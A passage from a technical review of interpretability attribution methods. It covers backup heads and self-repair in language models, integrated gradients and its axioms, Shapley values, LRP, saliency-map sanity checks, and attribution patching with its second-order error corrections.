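Most circuit studies also ablate groups of units, and the scores of single units or smaller groups may not predict the result. In experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the circuit lowered it more in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

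Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. The heads therefore seem to help in the first case and push towards the wrong name in the second, so no single number could describe their contribution in both.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the *cross-interaction* as the effect of noising two units together minus the sum of the effects of noising each separately. Its sign is the opposite of INT's in the test networks. Noising both inputs lowers the output by 1 in either network. The separate effects add up to 2 in the AND network, so the cross-interaction is −1, and to 0 in the OR network, so it is +1. A positive cross-interaction therefore suggests that two units can stand in for each other.

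GPT-2 small shows an overlap of this kind when it completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where it should prefer endings above 32. Ablating one early MLP block lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the 0.891 that the separate effects add up to.

### Backup heads and self-repair

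Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%. They then looked for the heads that were now affecting the logits directly, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Removing the name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

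Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, with the name movers as Suzy and the backups as Billy. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that only examines single heads in the intact model. A small formula shows how. Let p be the output of the primary head, b the output of the backup, and

y = p + (1 − p)b

When p is 1, changing the backup b does not change y, so the derivative of y with respect to b is zero. When p is 0, y equals b.

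Their remedy is to measure the effect of ablating each head, first with the name movers in place and then without them, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. As a control, they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and backup heads then ranked higher only 40% of the time, slightly below chance. They also removed the name movers while freezing the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, much as Halpern freezes the fact that Billy's rock missed. The margin then fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads compensate for the loss. The method requires knowing the primary heads in advance.

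The eight heads labeled "backup" behave quite differently from one another, though. Four of them resemble name movers, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 is a better example of a backup, since its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. L11H2 goes from hurting the answer to helping it. These differences may be partly because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by how strongly they affected the output after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown.

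Similar compensation appears in other tasks. In experiments on factual recall, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for *self-repair* on ordinary text. They compared what a head itself adds to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head's output is replaced by its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

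Some of this repair comes from how the model scales the residual stream, not from backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions come out larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair. They also found small sets of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write, and that erase less when a head is removed. They think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

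In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later units respond gradually as a signal weakens. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried a little over half of the effect. They then moved those neurons in steps from their value on a statement to their value on its opposite, and measured how much certain later units contributed to the verdict at each step. Most contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas the contribution of a unit that switched on only once the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and the contributions of 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

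If this is right, the compensating units already push against the verdict in the ordinary run, unlike Billy's rock, which is held in reserve. They push less when the signal they oppose weakens, so ablation reveals an existing dependence. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach. But their main experiment covers one task and a single answer token, and they picked the later units because those units' weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. This is a plausible account of some self-repair, but it would be premature to extend it to all cases.

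### Interaction as information

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that subtracting INT and ranking heads by PIE alone replaces one set of mistakes with another. Nine heads in the IOI circuit (the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) help to detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but PIE ranks only L5H5 that high, in nineteenth place. The corrupted prompt contains three different names, so restoring a signal about where the repeated name stood has no effect. These heads matter only in combination with others, like the inputs of the AND network.

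Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the corruption only swaps the two names, INT shrinks and the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. So agreement between the two methods doesn't guarantee that either has found the whole mechanism.

For these reasons, Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, where the same exposure can have opposite effects in different groups and the difference counts as a finding. In the IOI circuit, a positive PIE with a negative INT usually marks a head whose function other heads can take over. A PIE near zero with a large positive INT marks a head that has little effect unless other heads are active. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, because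 they hurt performance somewhat less when the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt.

However, INT does not show which other units a head interacts with. Both the induction heads and the negative name movers have positive INT, but ablating an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this by ablating pairs of heads. With 144 heads there are already 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger groups quickly becomes too large to test them all.

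The patterns were also easier to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. In a model whose functions are spread over many heads, each INT would mix several relationships. Even in GPT-2 small, PIE varies a lot between prompts, and its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. Two numbers per head also don't give a single ranking. Anyone who needs one has to decide how to divide the interaction among the units involved, for example equally, as Shapley values do.

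## Gradients and integrated gradients

One backward pass gives the *gradient*, the list of the metric's derivatives with respect to all the units. The entry for unit i, written ∂m/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the metric m changes when xᵢ moves slightly and the other units stay put. To turn this rate into a contribution, we multiply it by the distance between the unit's actual value xᵢ and its baseline value x′ᵢ:

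gradient times change = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this as a natural extension of the way people debug linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. When the baseline is zero, it is usually called *gradient × input*.

In the AND network, y = ab, the derivative with respect to a is b. At the actual values b is 1, so by symmetry each input scores 1. In the OR network, y = min(1, a + b), the output is flat at a = b = 1, so each input scores 0. These scores match the noising results. If we take the gradient at the baseline instead, each input scores 0 in the AND network and 1 in the OR network, which matches the denoising results. The matches are exact because each function is a straight line in one input when the other stays at 0 or 1, which is true of few real networks.

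### Saturation

Suppose a network has one input, a, and its output is y = min(1, 2a). Moving a from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1, so a contributed 1. But y reaches its maximum at a = ½ and is flat after that. The gradient is 2 at a = 0 and 0 at a = 1, so multiplying the gradient by the change in a gives either 2 or 0, depending on where we measure the gradient, instead of the correct value of 1.

This is the simplest form of the saturation problem from the first section. The gradient gives the function's slope at one point, but all of the function's increase may have occurred elsewhere.

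### Averaging the gradient along a path

In this example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1, and multiplying it by the change in a gives the right answer. *Integrated gradients* applies this idea to any number of units.

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that if we integrate a function's derivative over an interval, we get the function's total change. To use it with several units, we move them all from baseline to actual value together, along a straight line, as t goes from 0 to 1:

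x(t) = x′ + t(x − x′)

By the chain rule, the metric changes along this line at the rate

dm/dt = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

m(x) − m(x′) = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ(x(t)) dt

Each term on the right is the integrated gradients score of one unit, which is the unit's change multiplied by its average gradient along the line. The left side is the total change in the metric, so the equation also proves that the scores add up to that change.

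For both test networks, the line is a = b = t. In the AND network, the derivative with respect to a is b, which equals t and averages ½. In the OR network, the derivative is 1 until t reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so it also averages ½. Each input therefore scores ½ in both networks.

The proof needs extra conditions when a function has kinks, as ReLU networks do. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that it works if the function's steepness has an upper limit and the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for max(a, b) when the path follows the line a = b, because the function has a kink all along that line and its partial derivatives don't exist there. The same is true of min(a, b), the AND-like network that Shrikumar and colleagues use, so integrated gradients is undefined for our baseline and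 actual values, which both lie on that line.

In practice, we replace the integral by an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula uses the right-hand end of each step. On the AND network, four steps then give each input 0.625, for a total of 1.25 instead of 1, and twenty steps give 0.525 each, for a total of 1.05. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the true change and adding steps if the two differ. This check is useful, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the total.

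Each step of integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass, however many units there are. If we only care about one unit, ablating it takes less compute. But ablating each pixel of a 100 by 100 image separately takes 10,000 runs, far more compute than even 300 steps of integrated gradients.

The scores can also expose faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores, even though they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

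### The axioms

It is hard to check attribution scores by experiment. One common test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the prediction falls. But the prediction may fall just because the network has never seen such a strange image. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that separated faults of the method from faults of the model or the altered data, so they argued from *axioms*, properties that any reasonable method should have. The main ones are:

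- *Completeness*: the scores add up to m(x) − m(x′).
- *Sensitivity*: if the input differs from the baseline in just one unit, and the metric differs too, that unit's score is not zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two units never changes the metric, and they have the same baseline and the same actual value, they get the same score.
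- *Dummy*: a unit that never affects the metric scores zero.
- *Linearity*: if the metric is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Gradient times change fails the first two, as min(1, 2a) shows. Integrated gradients satisfies all six.

Completeness and symmetry together determine the scores in the test networks. The output rises by 1 and the two inputs are interchangeable, so each input must score ½. This explains the "natural guess" of half each. The drawback is that any method satisfying both axioms gives two redundant inputs the same scores as two inputs that are both necessary.

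### A family of paths

We could integrate the gradient along any path from the baseline to the actual values, not just the straight line, and the scores would still add up to the total change. Methods that do this are called *path methods*.

In the AND network, suppose we raise a first and b second. While a rises, b is 0 and the output doesn't change, so a scores 0. Then b rises and gets the full score of 1. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this by drawing the route on a square, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one. The score of a is the area below the route, and the score of b is the area above it. Every route divides the same total area of 1 between the two inputs, and the diagonal divides it equally.

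Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that turned out to need correction. They claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

The first relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about how to share the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand grows and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Without these assumptions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, although Friedman's theorem excludes such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that no score may be negative if the metric never falls as units move from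 their baselines towards their actual values. The axioms then allow only *monotone* path methods, in which no unit moves back towards its baseline, and averages of such methods.

As for the second claim, symmetry restricts the route only when two units share both a baseline and an actual value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a route that satisfies the axiom but is straight only in those cases. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it, but it shows that the straight line is not the only route that satisfies symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposed replacing the straight line with a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line in a curved space, and argued that this also preserves symmetry.

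Additional requirements can still single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that it is the only monotone path that satisfies symmetry and gives the same scores whether we measure a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Another of their results uses *proportionality*, which requires each score to be proportional to the unit's value when the metric depends only on the sum of the units and the baseline is zero. This makes sense when investors pool dollars in a common fund. They acknowledge that it is less obviously right for a neural network, and they doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

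Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about activations inside a network, derives the straight-line path from a requirement about coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that an activation lies entirely along one of them, that axis should get the whole score. A curved path would leave the axis and could give credit to directions in which the activation is zero. One commenter rejects completeness and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The reply was that scores need some such constraint to be properly normalised. The argument for integrated gradients therefore depends on how well the chosen extra axiom can be justified, and for some purposes even completeness is optional.

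### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff or cost among players. For attribution, we start with every unit at its baseline and switch the units to their actual values one at a time. We record how much the metric changes when each unit's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula, which for n units is

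score of i = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of units that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the metric when the units in S are switched on and the rest are off. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The inputs in the test networks can come in only two orders. In the AND network, the input that comes second gets 1 and the first gets 0. In the OR network, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each input gets ½ in either network.

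| Method | Each input, OR | Each input, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times change, at the actual values | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times change, at the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

With two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of its denoising effect, where it is turned on first, and its noising effect, where it is turned on last. With more units, the Shapley value also includes the cases where only some of the others are already on.

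Each order is a route along the edges of the square, or of an n-dimensional cube. The Shapley value averages over all n! routes, while integrated gradients uses only the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two by splitting each unit's change into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player. The random routes then concentrate near the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients.

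But the two methods can disagree when the Shapley value changes each input in one whole step. The function a²b has the same values as ab when a and b are each 0 or 1. The Shapley value depends only on those values, so it again gives ½ to each input, while integrated gradients gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a split like this is fairer because a enters the product twice. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the whole change to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective.

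*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that the Shapley value is the only method for a finite set of players that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and a form of symmetry. Integrated gradients doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem covers only players who are either present or absent. A neural network also has outputs for values in between, where infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms, according to Sundararajan and Najmi. The theorem also takes the value function v as given, so anyone who applies it must first decide what it means for a unit to be absent, which is the problem of choosing a baseline.

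The other drawback is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation has to consider all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units. Sampling a few orders reduces this, but each order still takes 10,000 runs for a 100 by 100 image. The runs also use images that mix original and baseline pixels, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses darkened copies of the whole image, which are usually less odd.

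### Changing the backward pass

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, also works backwards from the output, but it doesn't pass back derivatives. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the input. In the basic version, a neuron with relevance R gives each of its inputs

share of input i = R × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + …)

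where zᵢ is the activation of input i times the weight that connects it to the neuron. The shares add up to R, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small number, ε, to the denominator to keep it away from zero. In ReLU networks without *biases*, the constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, this variant is equivalent to gradient × input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note.

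With biases, the result can depend on how someone built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. In f, the last neuron receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 2. If the bias gets no share, LRP's basic rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. In g, the last neuron receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP thus violates implementation invariance, which is a defect if the question is how the output depends on the input, since f and g depend on it in the same way.

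*Guided backpropagation*, by contrast, passes derivatives back as usual but sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU. In the network f, this always gives x₂ a score of zero, even where raising x₂ lowers the output.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

For images, researchers usually display the scores as a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest scores. Guided backpropagation was popular partly because its maps look clean and outline the main object.

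In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

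Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layers, and got mixed results for integrated gradients and gradient × input. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the absolute values of the scores were still correlated with the originals. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its distance from the baseline, so the outline of the image can remain visible even when the weights are random. The researchers concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge an attribution map.

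Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain some of this. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a map of a random network might too. They designed tasks where the right map was known and would differ from a random network's map. In one task, each picture showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but it highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights and for one trained only on ordinary photographs.

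This is a good reply to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it doesn't answer the counterexample with f. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that passing the randomisation test may be too weak a requirement to tell methods apart.

### What a complete score cannot tell us

A more general objection applies to both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant, though people often draw both conclusions.

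Consider three functions of one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

| Function | Total change from 0 to 1 | Slope just below a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = a | 1 | 1 |
| y = min(1, 2a) | 1 | 0 |
| y = min(2a, 3 − 2a) | 1 | −2 |

Each function has only one input, so completeness requires that input to receive the whole change in output, a score of 1. Yet a small increase in a would raise the output of the first function, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. The score correctly gives the total change but provides no information about how the output responds to small changes near the actual value of a.

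The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone has only the attribution scores and wants to know which of two ways a model's output behaves when a feature moves within a certain distance of its actual value. If the method is complete and linear, they cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the list of axioms. It requires that, if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, a feature's score is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

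The proof makes two further assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values in question, as a black pixel usually does when we ask about small changes to a bright one. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in either way near the actual value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. As in the table, the proof fixes the behaviour near the actual value and changes the function elsewhere until the score is the same.

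This is a worst-case result, and it might not describe trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used way to approximate Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

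Despite the theorem, scores do show how a linear model behaves, and the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to a small enough change. The theorem also doesn't cover replacing a unit with its baseline, since that is not a nearby change, but a complete score can be uninformative there too. In the test networks, all four inputs score ½, while noising has an effect of 0 in one network and 1 in the other.

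*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, many different models may fit the data equally well, and no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to test whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, if the output never changes faster than the features do. The test would give no false positives and detect over 90% of real effects, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

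## Using gradients to estimate the effect of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every unit. Nanda proposed *attribution patching* as a fast substitute. It estimates the effects of all the patches from three passes through the network by applying gradient times change to activations inside the network, with each unit's value on the other prompt as the baseline.

In this section, M(a) is the metric as a function of one unit's activation, a. Patching changes the activation from a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between the unit's values on the two prompts. The true effect of the patch is

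Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M were a straight line, its slope at a would give us the whole change. Attribution patching treats it as one:

estimate = ∇M · δ

Here ∇M is the vector of derivatives of the metric with respect to each coordinate of the activation, and the dot means we multiply matching entries and add the products. This sum is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion of M around a.

We take the gradient in the corrupted run to estimate the effect of denoising, and in the clean run to estimate the effect of noising. Both estimates are exact in the OR and AND networks, but even exact estimates differ from each other wherever the effects of noising and denoising differ.

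### Why three passes are enough

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt and store its derivative with respect to every activation.
4. For each unit, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the derivative and add up the coordinates.

The third step works for all units at once because a single backward pass computes the derivatives for every activation in the network. The pass starts at the output and uses the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above. All the estimates start from the same corrupted run, so they can share these derivatives, whereas each real patch creates a different run.

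A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head of GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-token prompt. The speedup grows with the number of units. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

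The scores are also additive within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. We can't add scores across layers, because the gradient for a head in layer 3 already includes its effects through the heads in layer 7.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to search for important units, then actually patching the most promising ones. Missing an important unit in this search is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because patching will show that a unit was overrated, but the missed units won't be patched.

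### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the terms that attribution patching leaves out:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the unit's coordinates. The quantity δᵀHδ measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. If the curvature doesn't change too abruptly, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's length.

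Suppose M(x) = x³ and the patch moves x from 1 to 2, so δ = 1. At x = 1, the first derivative, 3x², is 3, and the second derivative, 6x, is 6.

| Method | Calculation | Change in M |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 2³ − 1³ | 7 |
| First-order estimate | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Second-order estimate | 3 + ½ × 6 × 1² | 6 |
| Two second-order steps | 2.25 + 4.5 | 6.75 |

The last row shows the estimate from two steps, with both derivatives computed again at x = 1.5. The first step gives 3 × 0.5 + ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 2.25, and the second gives 6.75 × 0.5 + ½ × 9 × 0.5² = 4.5. Zhang and Wang show that with K steps, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In this example, two steps reduce the error from 1 to ¼.

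Their *reliability score* compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. For x³ the score is 3/3 = 1, so the missing term is as large as the estimate. Because the score ignores the remainder, it understates the actual error, which is 4/3 of the estimate.

We can compute the second-order term without computing the full Hessian, which has a million entries for a unit with 1,000 coordinates. We take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is a single number, and differentiate it to get Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ then gives the second-order term. This requires one extra backward pass.

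Computing this correction separately for each unit would take more computation than patching the unit, which needs only a forward pass. Zhang and Wang therefore describe a batched version that computes one product for all units and reads off each unit's coordinates. On Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching. But the batched product also includes second derivatives that mix one unit with another. In the AND network, denoising a alone has no effect, and the second derivative with respect to a alone is 0, but changing both inputs in the product gives a correction of ½ for a. The batched version is therefore a good estimate of single-unit patching only when such interactions are small.

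### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important units that attribution patching misses and found two common causes of these misses. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each available position, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes to its key make almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, but a patch can make a much larger change to the key.

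Suppose a position's score is 6 above the level at which it would get half the weight, and a patch moves it to 6 below. Its weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope at the start is only about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is −12 × 0.0025, or −0.03. The reliability score is about 6, which correctly indicates a problem. But the second-order correction only brings the estimate to −0.21, because derivatives on the flat part of the curve contain little information about the steep part.

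AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

estimate = sum over positions of (patched weight − original weight) × ∂M/∂weight

That formula applies to a query. A key can affect the weights at several later positions, so its estimate adds up the effects on all of them. Computing the new weights for every query and key takes less work than two forward passes.

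The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the metric directly by 2 but lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To find such heads, AtP\* uses *GradDrop*, which runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the blocked layer. Blocking the layer responsible for the −1.98 raises the head's estimate to 2. The average no longer estimates the true effect of 0.2, but we are much less likely to miss the head.

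Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching did better than the alternatives that patched units individually or in groups, and AtP\* improved on it further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt. They evaluated only the ranking of the units, so the results don't show whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

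Kramár and colleagues also check for units that AtP\* still misses. They patch random subsets of the units and compare the results with and without each low-ranked unit. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the ranking could have missed.

### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Another remedy for flat regions is to measure the gradient at several points. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG, takes these points from a straight line between the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use five:

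score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average of ∂M/∂a over the points

The "edge" in the name is a connection from one unit to another. The method scores an edge by combining the change in the first unit's output with the gradient at the second unit's input. Li and Subramani use the formula above to score the units themselves.

The whole input moves along the path, so every unit changes at once. If we apply the formula to the inputs of the test networks with enough points, each change has an effect of size ½ in both networks, as it does with integrated gradients. This result matches neither noising nor denoising.

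To recover the effect of patching a alone, we would have to move a along its own path while keeping b fixed. Zhang and Wang use this version as a benchmark for accuracy. With ten points per head, it takes 10,240 backward passes for one prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, while patching the model's 1,024 heads directly takes 1,024 forward passes. Integrated gradients therefore saves computation only when many units share a path, and then it no longer estimates the effect of patching a single unit.

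### Replacing the gradient

*Relevance patching* (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) addresses noisy gradients in deep networks. It keeps the difference between the two activations but multiplies it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of the gradient. It still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. One of RelP's rules treats that size as constant during the backward pass, whereas an ordinary gradient includes the effect of a small change in the stream on its size. This makes sense when a patch replaces the whole stream, because the clean and corrupted streams usually have similar sizes, though they may point in quite different directions. Kramár and colleagues mention the same adjustment as a likely improvement to attribution patching.

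Another rule replaces the slope of an activation function with its output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and the current value. For min(1, 2a) at a = 1, this gives 1, whereas the gradient is 0. The rule is exactly right for a patch that moves a from 1 to 0, but for a patch from 1 to ½ it predicts a fall of ½, although the output doesn't change. It works best when the patched value is close to zero, so it uses zero as a second baseline alongside the corrupted prompt.

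The appropriate rules also depend on the architecture, which makes RelP less automatic than methods that use ordinary gradients.

### How well the estimates match patching

In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, attribution patching worked well for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Patching the residual stream makes a large change, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small ones. The first MLP block seems to act as an extension of the token vectors. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the values halfway between two of them may have no useful meaning, and the gradient at one token may poorly predict the effect of switching to another.

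Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). The table shows the median error for different units in Pythia-410M, relative to the true effect of patching.

| Unit | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
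| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

They argue that the errors come mainly from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinearity at the unit. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared the local curvature f″(z) with the curvature of the whole metric. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and its correlation with the local curvature was 0.04. Using local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, so local curvature predicts the error poorly.

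However, the correction they tried was ½f″(z)δ², which ignores how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric. If the neuron's output is h = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) × dM/dh + f′(z)² × d²M/dh²

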